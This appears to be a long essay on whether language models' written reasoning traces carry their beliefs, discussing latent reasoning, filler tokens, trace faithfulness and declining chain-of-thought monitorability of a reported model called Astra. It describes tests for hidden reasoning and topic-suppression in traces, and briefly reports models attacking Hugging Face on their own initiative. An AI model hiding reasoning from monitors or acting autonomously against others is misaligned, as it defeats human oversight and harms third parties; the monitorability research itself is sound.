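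*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports immediate objections from safety researchers, because developers rely on reading traces to find out what their models are doing. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' traces had been one of the few ways to reconstruct what happened.

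Several people Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, argued that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and asked for an industry standard on keeping traces readable. His argument applies even if Astra's own trace is perfectly clear.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, "including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the longest chain of operations, including the repeats in a looped model. Pachocki agreed that monitoring through the chain of thought was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons were "not contingent on architecture changes".

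Pachocki's statement would fit a model that runs all its layers twice, as Raschka notes, but also one with twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka thinks a loop is highly likely, but OpenAI has not confirmed one. The statement does imply that the longest series of dependent steps that fits between two written words has at most doubled from GPT-4 to Astra. That is far less than the increase in Huginn, where 32 passes made the model more than sixteen times as deep as a single pass would.

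A looped model produces no words during the loop, but it can still write out its reasoning before its final answer. Huginn wrote out its arithmetic, the Inkling variant writes legible traces, and Astra, a reasoning model, writes a trace before its answer. Some of the alarm came from misunderstanding this. Kahn, for example, writes that the final answer is the only natural-language output of a looped model.

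However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports a decline on the company's standard tests of monitorability, or how well an observer can identify what a model is doing. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information than earlier models' did. Raschka says the system card links the decline mostly to shorter, less informative traces.

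The cause is harder to establish. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models' growing intelligence, not to changes in architecture. Raschka makes a similar argument from two earlier OpenAI models. The smaller, GPT-5.6 Luna, needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to do equally well, and nobody concludes that Sol is hiding its reasoning, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. This shows that a trace can be short without the model hiding anything, but it doesn't explain the system card's result, which concerns what the trace reveals about misbehaviour.

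OpenAI also looked for signs that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence of this. If Astra did hide reasoning this way, the sentential account would fail for those sentences, because what they appear to mean would differ from the reasoning they encode.

### Reasoning with no trace at all

Making a model answer without its written steps is a more direct way to find out how much it depends on them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models reason without written steps and how far they can control what those steps contain, using both as indirect measures of monitorability.

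They found that reasoning without a trace improves as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the network after its initial training on large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. For $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The link probably exists because people leave out steps when they write. A text may go straight from "Rex is a dax" to calling him a blicket, and a model can predict "blicket" well only if it makes the missing inference without writing it out. Ordinary training on text therefore rewards silent inference, and did so long before Coconut was built.

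Wang and colleagues, including Pachocki, also found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a written trace. This finding qualifies the earlier reply about Astra but doesn't contradict it, because traces could become less informative with no change in architecture, and such a change could still speed up the process. draganover (2026) takes the same view of looping in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, which gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity. That evidence is a correlation and cannot isolate perplexity as the cause, because models that predict text better are usually also larger and trained on more data.

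*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One test used maths problems that the models had to solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition maths student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had only solved problems that would take such a student six minutes at most.

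These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people. They do not mean that Astra goes through 40 minutes of human steps one by one. It may recognise a pattern that a student would have to work out, or follow several lines of reasoning at once. The times also can't be compared with the 37 seconds for the Inkling variant, which came from a different set of tasks.

In AISI's test, Astra's horizon is more than six times that of any earlier model, while by Pachocki's limit its depth is at most twice GPT-4's. Extra depth is therefore unlikely to account for all of the jump, unless the earlier models were much shallower than GPT-4. The rest would have to come from layers that do more in each pass, as one would expect from the finding about perplexity. For comparison, tripling the passes through the middle layers in the Inkling variant multiplied the horizon by 2.3.

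### Whether the sentences have disappeared

The released models described here still write their reasoning in sentences, whereas Coconut replaces the written trace with vectors. AISI also tested whether models could keep a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, and recent models still had difficulty sustaining this in traces of tens of thousands of words. The test requires a written trace, so it could not be run on models that no longer write out their reasoning.

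Models now need to write out their reasoning for fewer problems. They stopped needing to for puzzles like Rex's years ago, and they no longer need to for some competition problems. When Astra solves one of these competition problems with no written working, it completes the entire argument without a sentence for any of the steps. This is a harder case for the sentential account than anything Huginn does between two words, because there is no trace nearby to which the beliefs could belong. This holds whether or not OpenAI used a loop. If the answer depends on intermediate conclusions, an ordinary transformer that gets it right without a trace has also reached those conclusions in its hidden states.

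A shorter reasoning trace doesn't necessarily mean that a model has moved steps into its hidden vectors. Suppose a model used to write "Rex is a dax. Rex is a zug. That leads nowhere. Rex is a wug. Rex is a blicket." One newer model drops the detour through zugs because it no longer makes that mistake. Another drops "Rex is a wug" because it makes the inference without writing it. Only the second model has moved a step from its sentences into its vectors, but neither token counts nor the legibility of the remaining text can distinguish the two cases. Researchers would have to look for the missing step in the hidden states and check whether the answer depends on it.

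Longer tasks still require writing. But a model that can do work between written steps that would take a student 40 minutes could leave most of its intermediate conclusions out of the trace and write down only the few it needs for later steps.

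## The view that written sentences carry the model's beliefs

The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the language of thought hypothesis in 1975 and gave it its modern form. Philosophers often say that the mental sentence behind a belief is in the thinker's "belief box". The box is a metaphor for the sentence's role, and a sentence is in it if the thinker draws inferences from it and acts on it.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Fodor limited the hypothesis to beliefs that are active in someone's thinking, under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He did not claim that every belief has its own sentence. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, for example, but few had a mental sentence with that meaning before someone raised the question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that a chess program can "think" it should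 get its queen out early although nothing in the program has that meaning. Fodor answered that the program never uses such a rule, so it doesn't need to represent it. By the same reasoning, a model can solve the Rex puzzle without representing the laws of logic. But if it reaches "blicket" by first concluding that Rex is a wug, something in it has to represent that conclusion.

### Fodor's conditions on belief

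In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor set three conditions for a psychological theory to count as accepting that beliefs and desires exist. The theory must describe states that can be true or false, that have causes and effects, and that largely behave as common sense expects, so that their effects fit their content. For example, someone who wants orange juice and believes there is some in the refrigerator will tend to go to the refrigerator.

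Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) point out in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, their review of the book, that Fodor stipulated these conditions and declined to argue for them. None of the conditions mentions sentences. A map or a vector could meet all three, so written sentences that meet them qualify as vehicles of belief but are not the only possible kind. Fodor argues for sentences separately, based on how thoughts recombine, and those arguments bear on whether a vector can have the structure of a proposition.

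### Agents that keep their beliefs in text files

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies Fodor's conditions to language agents, which are programs built around a language model, with files that record in ordinary language what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. The main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program writes each agent's observations into a file called the memory stream. The model rates how important the memories are and picks out the relevant ones, which the program then supplies when the model plans the agent's day. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there.

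The sentences in the memory stream can be true or false, and they affect what the agent does because the program passes them to the model. Their effects also fit their content, since someone who reads them can make sense of the agent's behaviour and often predict it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis and that "their language of thought is English".

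Their argument is about agents that store beliefs as text. Extending it to a reasoning trace takes further steps, and the easiest concerns the kind of belief. A sentence in the memory stream may go unread for days, so it is mostly a stored belief, whereas a line in a trace is at best an occurrent belief, one that is active in thinking. Fodor's hypothesis was about occurrent beliefs, so it fits a line the model is using better than it fits an unread memory.

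Beliefs are harder to identify in a trace than in Smallville's memory stream, where the program treats every entry as true. A trace can contain "Suppose Rex is a gorple", or a guess that the model withdraws two lines later, in the same format as the model's conclusions. A line belongs in the belief box only if later steps rely on it, so only some lines will qualify.

The causal role of a line in a reasoning trace is also less certain. When a Smallville agent plans its Tuesday, the model gets information about Monday only from the text that the program supplies, so if a sentence is missing, so is the information. A model that writes "Rex is a wug" may already have worked this out in its hidden states, which later positions can use directly. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each step a person writes on a scratchpad is a key input to the next, but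 that this isn't necessarily true of a model, and some steps in a trace may do nothing.

### "Rex is a wug" as a belief

The written line "Rex is a wug" easily meets the condition of being true or false. It is a separate item with a clear beginning and end, and it follows from the premises. Chalmers compares written reasoning to thinking out loud and calls it "pre-interpreted" because it is already in propositional form.

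Chalmers also cites evidence that traces often misstate why a model gave its answer. This weakens the sentential account less than it might seem to, because people are often wrong about why they hold the beliefs they do. Similarly, the sentence "I chose blicket because of the third premise" may be a false claim about the model even if "Rex is a wug", a claim about Rex, states something the model believes.

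Researchers can test the causal condition by editing a line and letting the model continue. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to write out long multiplication. The model was almost always right with written steps, but without them it struggled with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. The researchers replaced one number in a trace, deleted everything after it and had the model finish. In one case the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7 and had written a carry of 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 7 instead of 5 as the next digit and gave the product as 59,471 instead of 59,451.

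The new product is what correct arithmetic gives with a carry of 4, so the written number's effect matched its content. An arbitrary trigger could have changed the product to anything. Similarly, changing "Rex is a wug" to "Rex is a gorple" could change the model's answer if the model works from that line instead of going back to the premises.

Some edits did not change the result. When the model was multiplying 7967 by 1, a false carry changed the next digit, but the model still wrote the correct product, apparently by copying 7967. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason edits failed in multiplication. The Rex puzzle is also easy enough to solve with a shortcut, so the line about wugs might not affect the answer, even if similar lines are essential in longer problems.

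Zhu and colleagues also found that the model did about as well or better when they trained it on traces without "digit", "carry" and similar words. A step then looked like "7*2 5 1", where 5 is the digit to write down and 1 is the carry. This is still a sentential vehicle, though not an English sentence, because it has separate, reusable parts in an order that matters. In another version, they replaced each step with a single vector trained to encode the digit and the carry. Accuracy was nearly the same on multiplication but fell by 9% on one size of a grid puzzle that involved larger numbers. The editing results are good evidence that written steps can be vehicles, but the vector results suggest that vectors can serve much of the same function.

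Written reasoning also affects judgments that have no exact method. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave two models three kinds of task, such as judging whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, and the researchers asked it several times for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers was explained by which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Since the model and the case were the same, that variation must have come from differences in the text the model happened to write.

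The main experiment in that study bears on whether models behave as common sense expects believers to. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about every case, some about probabilities and others about decisions, such as whether to take a bet. They used some of the answers to estimate a single number, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and weaker models did much worse. So capable models largely behave as common sense expects. But the estimate comes from behaviour alone, so it can't show whether the belief is in a sentence or a hidden state.

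### What a model gains by choosing a word

Another argument for the sentential account is that writing a word commits the model to it. Suppose that after "Rex is a" the model gives "blicket" a probability of 0.6 and "gorple" 0.4. The question of what Rex is stays open, in a sense, until the program picks a word, such as "blicket", and the rest of the run builds on it. Judging that something is so also closes a question, so the choice of a word is a natural place to look for an occurrent belief.

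Commitment also helps with exact calculation. If noise slightly lowers the probability a model gives to a carry of 2, the model still writes 2, and the next step starts from an exact digit. If the model passes on a vector instead, the small error carries into the next step. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, develop this argument to explain why Coconut did better than written reasoning on ProsQA but worse on GSM8K. The argument is about accuracy, and applying it to belief is a further step.

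They call noise "sub-decisional" if it changes the scores of the possible tokens without changing which one scores highest. Let $s_M^*$ be the last of $M$ written steps in a run without noise, and $\hat{s}_M$ the same step in a run with only sub-decisional noise. They prove that

$$P(\hat{s}_M \neq s_M^*) = 0.$$

This follows almost directly from the definition, since noise that never changes a choice cannot change the text. It also assumes that the program always picks the top token. If the program picks tokens at random according to their scores, even a small change in the scores can change which token it picks.

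For latent reasoning, they assume that each step adds fresh random noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, to each of the $d$ numbers in the vector. A constant $L$ limits how much a step can magnify an error that is already there. If $E_M$ is the total error after $M$ steps, their result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|E_M\|^2\big] = \frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\, d\sigma^2.$$

With six latent thoughts, the expected squared error is 1.3 times that of a single step if $L$ is 0.5, but 103 times if $L$ is 1.5. The formula is exact only if every step multiplies every error by $L$. Otherwise it gives an upper limit. If $L$ is below 1, the error levels off as the number of steps grows. The theorem therefore shows how errors could build up in latent reasoning, but not that they must ruin a long calculation.

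Zou and colleagues measure commitment by the probability of the top token, which they call the Symbolic Index, $I$. The gap between the two highest scores is at least $\log\frac{I}{1-I}$. That is about 0.4 when $I$ is 0.6 and 4.6 when it is 0.99, so it takes far more noise to overturn a confident choice. The price is that the model gives less weight to alternatives. They express this as a limit on how close the model's probabilities $p$ can be to an even spread $q$ over $B$ options:

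$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) \ge \log B + I \log I + (1-I)\log\frac{1-I}{B-1}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and its value depends on their order. The inequality fails in the order printed. With three options at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the left side is 0.057 and the right side is 0.059. Swapping $p$ and $q$ makes it hold, and the trade-off between certainty and breadth exists in either order.

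The experiments compared written reasoning with Coconut, using GPT-2. In Coconut's latent thoughts, the top token's probability stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA, compared with nearly 1 in written reasoning. As more noise was added, the accuracy of written reasoning held steady up to a threshold and then dropped sharply. Coconut's accuracy fell from the start, and faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA.

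The noise test favoured written reasoning, however, because the noise in the text model was added just before the choice of token, and that choice filters it out. Noise added earlier could also have reached later positions through the stored keys and values. The low probabilities are hard to interpret too, because Coconut's training never rewarded a latent thought for pointing to a single word. Even in a text model, a low top probability need not mean uncertainty about the facts. Rex is both a wug and a zug, so a model may split its probability between those two words only because either could come next.

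Other results also weaken the explanation. Pause tokens did as well as latent thoughts on ProsQA, and LOTUS nearly matched written reasoning on GSM8K without first turning its vectors into words. Exact reasoning seems to need definite intermediate results, but a model can get them either by choosing words or from vectors that training has matched to particular words or digits.

Choosing a word is not always a judgment either. If the program happens to draw "gorple", which the model gave a probability of 0.4, the text commits the model to an answer it had rated less likely than another. The sentence would still have to guide what the model does next to count as a belief.

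### A strong form and a weak form

These arguments best support a weak form of the sentential account, on which written sentences carry a model's occurrent beliefs when those sentences are present and in use. In other cases, something else could carry its beliefs. On the strong form, only written sentences carry occurrent beliefs, so a model can't have an occurrent belief without a written sentence.

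A follower of Fodor could hold the strong form and still accept a sentence encoded in vectors, because Fodor's mental language is not English. Neither Fodor nor Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini restrict the view to written sentences. None of them was writing about latent reasoning, so the consequences for Coconut and looped models have to be worked out.

When Coconut works on the Rex puzzle, the premises are still in its context as sentences. If only written sentences can carry beliefs, Coconut can believe that every dax is a wug while it uses that premise, and that Rex is a blicket when it writes the answer, but it never believes the intermediate step that Rex is a wug. ProsQA's written traces didn't state that step either, so replacing them with latent thoughts removes few beliefs, if any.

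The consequences are more serious on GSM8K, where the written equations give results that are not in the question. Coconut solves about a third of the problems without writing any equations. A defender of the strong form can say that Coconut does this without believing the intermediate results. That could be right, since the human visual system judges distance through steps that few people would call beliefs. But if a latent thought and a written equation supply the same result to the next step, the defender has to explain why only the equation carries a belief. The weak form leaves open whether the latent thought carries one too.

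A looped model such as Huginn still writes sentences, and both forms of the view allow those sentences to carry beliefs. They differ over whether the hidden state can carry a belief before the model writes it down. Huginn can make 32 passes before it writes "wug" in "Rex is a wug". Suppose the state settles on "wug" by the sixteenth pass and the remaining passes change nothing. If only written sentences count, the model doesn't yet believe that Rex is a wug, even though the state that will produce the word is already fixed. A defender could reply that writing the word is making the judgment, just as people sometimes make up their minds by putting a thought into words. The weak form allows the hidden state to carry the belief before the sentence does.

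If only written sentences carry a model's beliefs, then a model can also, oddly, lose a belief by getting better at a puzzle. A new model that can infer "Rex is a wug" within its layers may no longer write the sentence, so it would no longer count as believing that Rex is a wug.

### Animals and infants

A common objection to tying belief to language is that dogs and babies seem to believe things. A dog that saw its owner put a ball in a cupboard will scratch at the cupboard door. Psychologists also studied a man who could no longer produce or understand sentences after brain damage, but who still drove and managed his family's finances. If belief required sentences of English or any other spoken language, dogs, babies and this man would have no beliefs.

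Fodor's version avoids this, because a dog could have a mental language without speaking one. Still, not all animal thinking looks sentence-like. Most researchers now accept that mammals find their way using mental maps, and such maps don't obviously contain anything like "not", "or" or "every". Millière and Buckner describe accounts of reasoning on which an animal can make inferences by comparing maps or models, without a sentence-like format. If a rat's map can carry its belief about where the food is, belief doesn't require even a mental language.

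A defender could limit the strong form to beliefs with logical structure, because sentences can represent that something is not the case, or that one of two things is true, more easily than maps can. This argument would support the claim for "Every dax is a wug", which is about every member of a class. It would give much less support for "Rex is a wug", which puts one individual in one category, as a map does when it shows a town inside a county.

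The remaining option is to limit the strong form to language models. Perhaps belief in general doesn't need sentences, but current models happen to form their beliefs by writing them. Animals and infants would then be irrelevant, but the strong form would become a factual claim about how these models work, and a single latent thought that met all of Fodor's conditions would refute it.

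## The view that the sentences were a by-product of decoding

A text-reasoning model's program makes it turn a vector into a word after every pass. Perhaps the hidden states carried the model's beliefs all along, and the sentences were only a by-product of this decoding step. If so, Coconut lost nothing important when its training removed the sentences.

People who call a reasoning trace an artifact of decoding may be making any of three claims. The first is that the trace consists of sentences only because the model's vocabulary consists of words and it learned from sentences. The second is that human readers supply the meaning of the words, and the model doesn't use them with that meaning. The third is that the written steps don't contribute to the answer, which would be the same without them.

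Either of these claims could be true without the other. If a model wrote "Rex is a wug" as a code for "go back to the third premise", the line would affect the answer but would not be about wugs, though a reader would think it was. A line could also mean what it appears to mean but have no effect on anything.

The claim about form is the weakest objection to the sentential account. A person's sentences get their form from the language that person grew up with, and nobody concludes from this that the sentences express no thoughts. The account faces a more serious problem if the model uses the words differently or doesn't use them at all, because the account requires a sentence to have effects that fit its content.

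### Tokens as state

In *State over Tokens*, published in December 2025, Levy and colleagues reject the idea that a trace explains how the model reached its answer, but they don't think the trace is useless. They describe it as the state of a computation, meaning whatever one pass has to leave behind for the next. If $S_k$ is the text after $k$ new tokens and $M$ is one pass through the model, including the choice of a token, then

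$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the new token at the end.

Their main example is a program for the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number is a sum of products of earlier ones. The program gets 42, for instance, as

$$1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1.$$

On each pass the program reads the list so far, computes the next number and adds it. The last pass needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but the list doesn't show what the program did with them. Another program could compute two numbers per pass and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the list back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work just as well, but anyone who took the 15 to mean fifteen would misread it.

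This framework conflicts with the claim that written steps are idle, since it treats the text as the source of everything the next pass does. The sentential account is compatible with most of the framework, because a belief that Rex is a wug doesn't have to explain how the model arrived at it. Similarly, the 14 in the list represents the fifth Catalan number even though it doesn't explain the 42.

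A private code would be a problem for the account. The Catalan example shows that one is possible, and Levy and colleagues suspect that real encodings are far more intricate than adding 10. But they also suggest that we have reason to expect words to keep their ordinary meanings, because models learn from an enormous amount of text that uses words that way, and a code would either go against that training or take extra computation. They leave open whether language is especially well suited to this kind of state.

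### Whether latent thoughts count as state

Levy and colleagues don't count the key-value cache as state, because the model can recompute it from the tokens. By the same reasoning, Coconut's latent thoughts aren't state either, since the prompt alone determines them.

However, that test excludes too much. When a program always picks the most probable token, the prompt also determines the whole written trace. Only sampled words record something the prompt doesn't determine. If the model gives "wug" a probability of 0.6 and "zug" 0.4, the text records which word was drawn, and a second run may draw the other. Levy and colleagues address this in an aside by treating the random seed as part of the input, which makes even sampled words recomputable.

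Boman's scheme has one store for the token history and another for the activations and the cache, and it treats the random bits as a separate input to the choice of each token. Coconut's vectors don't fit neatly into either store, because they are activations that the program puts where the history would have a token.

A more useful difference is how much work it takes to restore the cache or the latent thoughts once they are lost. The model can rebuild the cache in one pass over the text, but one pass over the question restores only Coconut's first latent thought. Each later thought needs the previous one as input, so if the thoughts are lost halfway through, the model has to repeat the steps in order. The thoughts therefore fill the role that Levy and colleagues give to state, which is to let the next pass continue from where the last one stopped. Levy and colleagues also list vectors like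 Coconut's among the alternative media for state.

So "state" can mean a record of something the prompt didn't determine, or work that the model would otherwise have to repeat. Sampled words are state in both senses, while latent thoughts and words chosen without sampling are state only in the second.

Forming a belief depends on making progress in reasoning. The premises already entail that Rex is a blicket, but a person who works this out still acquires a belief. The information that sampling a word adds may also be trivial, if it records only which of two truths about Rex the model happened to mention. The argument that a belief requires the commitment of choosing a word is separate, and applies equally to words chosen without sampling.

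### What happens without well-formed sentences

A language model reasons in sentences because it can only output tokens from its vocabulary, and it learned to arrange them from human text. It is less clear whether the model still needs sentences to reason once it has learned to write them.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested this with computer-generated maths problems. A typical problem is to work out how many organs a salt marsh contains, given how many manatees live there and what organs each one has. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. The models differed only in their training traces. Some were trained on traces whose opening sentences had been scrambled into one unreadable block, some on traces that belonged to other problems, and one on answers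 alone.

| Traces used in training | 15 operations or fewer | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

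A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the scores of 16% to 18% on the hardest problems are barely better than that baseline.

A little scrambling did no harm. With 30% scrambled, the model wrote the same kind of jumble at the start of every trace, yet it did far better on 15-operation problems than the model with no trace. But scrambling everything was worse than writing no trace. Word order clearly helped these models, but the experiment doesn't show whether they needed it for the sentence form or for the content, because once the words are out of order, the trace no longer shows which number belongs to which quantity.

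A better test is to change the form and keep the content. The multiplication traces that Zhu and colleagues reduced to strings such as "7*2 5 1" passed that test, but they still had separate parts in a fixed order. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) goes further by training a model to reason in abstract tokens that aren't words of any human language. These tokens can still store results for later use, so a model's working doesn't have to read as English. Some structure may still be necessary, if only to keep results separate.

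### Reasoning over rows of dots

In the extreme case, the trace has no content. Researchers put a row of dots, or some other fixed filler, between the question and the answer. Like the pause tokens in the Coconut experiments, the dots are the same for every question, but they give the model extra positions to compute at.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) found a clear benefit from putting plain dots before the answer. In the main task, a small four-layer model was given a list of short digit strings and had to say whether any three of them added up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. On lists of twelve strings, the model scored 66%, close to guessing, when it answered at once, and 100% with dots. Dots suit this task because it splits into parts that don't depend on one another. The model can add one pair of strings at each dot, and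 its next layer can check all the pairs for a matching third.

The result depended on special training. Half of the training examples had the pairwise sums written out, in a format that the dots could replace. A model trained only on examples with dots did no better than one that answered immediately, and neither did models trained on written examples in which each step depended on the last. The commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not improve when given filler.

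Newer models can use filler tokens without being trained to do so. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 900 fairly easy competition problems and made it answer without writing out any reasoning. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300. Placeholder Latin worked equally well.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. They read the hidden states at the dots with the logit lens, which shows what words a hidden state would produce if the model decoded it immediately. On questions that required adding the atomic numbers of two elements,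 the first number tended to show up at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually still there and the sum was missing.

They also tested whether the model uses the information at the dots. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the keys and values at 100 dots in one question with those from the other. On average, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The information at the dots therefore affects the answer, though the model evidently has other ways to reach it.

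Filler can also raise accuracy without hidden working of this kind. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler, including animal names and Fibonacci numbers, and found gains of up to 13 percentage points across 13 models. On multiplication, one of the models still improved when they stopped the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, so nothing at those positions could have been about the question. Higher accuracy with filler is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless researchers also find the intermediate results.

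In Brauer's experiments, if DeepSeek has an occurrent belief about the atomic number of tungsten while it processes the dots, no written sentence carries that belief. This rules out the strong form of the sentential account unless its defenders deny that the model believes anything at that stage. It doesn't affect the weak form, which applies only where there are sentences to use.

### Whether readers supply the meaning

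Words mean what speakers use them to mean, so in one sense people supply the meaning of every word, whether in a trace or a book. The claim about traces therefore has to be that the model's use of the words has little to do with that shared meaning.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found evidence that people misread traces. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, they took traces that two models had written for easy maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They then showed 80 university graduates four earlier sentences and asked which one would change the later sentence if it were missing. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

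One of the published questions shows what the test measures, though. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model began its next step differently without it. Removing the obvious choice, an earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, changed nothing because the model could still find the length of the sprints in the problem. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting why a trace takes the course it does, but it doesn't show that "60 meters" means something else to the model.

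Paraphrasing is a more direct way to test for a private code. If the useful information were in the exact wording, paraphrasing should remove most of it. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* trained a model on reasoning traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had paraphrased, and the model was almost as accurate on MATH as one trained on the originals. This is strong evidence against a code in the wording, though a code in the order of the steps could have survived. The most obvious thing the two sets of traces had in common was their ordinary meaning.

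*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, presents the opposing case. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls reasoning traces "mumblings" and compares them to the muttering people do to jog their memory, where the particular words hardly matter. In 2025 his laboratory found that models trained on incorrect or irrelevant traces did as well on a formal reasoning task as models trained on correct ones.

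The manatee experiments, which Kambhampati co-authored, narrow that result considerably, because traces helped substantially only when they were about the problem. Models trained on other problems' traces wrote nothing relevant but still answered 82% of the problems within the training range. That average came mostly from short problems, though, and the irrelevant traces weren't helping, since the model that wrote no trace scored 88%. On problems of 20 operations, the model with correct traces scored 83% and the one with other problems' traces scored 17%.

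The sentences could be about the problem without meaning what readers take them to mean, since a consistent code could be about the problem too. But when Zhu and colleagues edited a carry, the model took the new digit at face value, which would not have happened with a code like the Catalan one. This result comes from one model on one kind of sum, but it supports the same conclusion as the paraphrases.

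### Counting the idle steps

The best-known figures on idle steps come from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, which they have since updated with newer models. They stop a trace after a given step, add "The final result is", and record how probable the model finds the answer it eventually gave. They repeat this with the numbers in that step slightly altered. The step's score is

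$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in that probability. They measure it once with the earlier steps left alone and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second. The score is then $(0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16$. The second measurement picks up steps that could lead the model to the answer by themselves, even if it doesn't need them when everything else is in order.

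Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it shifts the probability by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps in traces from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Quanta Magazine based its report that between 30% and 60% of steps have minimal causal impact on these figures. Many of the decorative steps were calculations, and some were passages in which the model appeared to check its own work.

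The scores probably overstate how much of a trace contributes nothing to the answer. For example, if a model has to answer right after the second step of a ten-step calculation, it can't reach the correct answer whether that step is right or wrong, so the step scores close to zero. The eight later steps may still build on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, which we would expect if this happens often.

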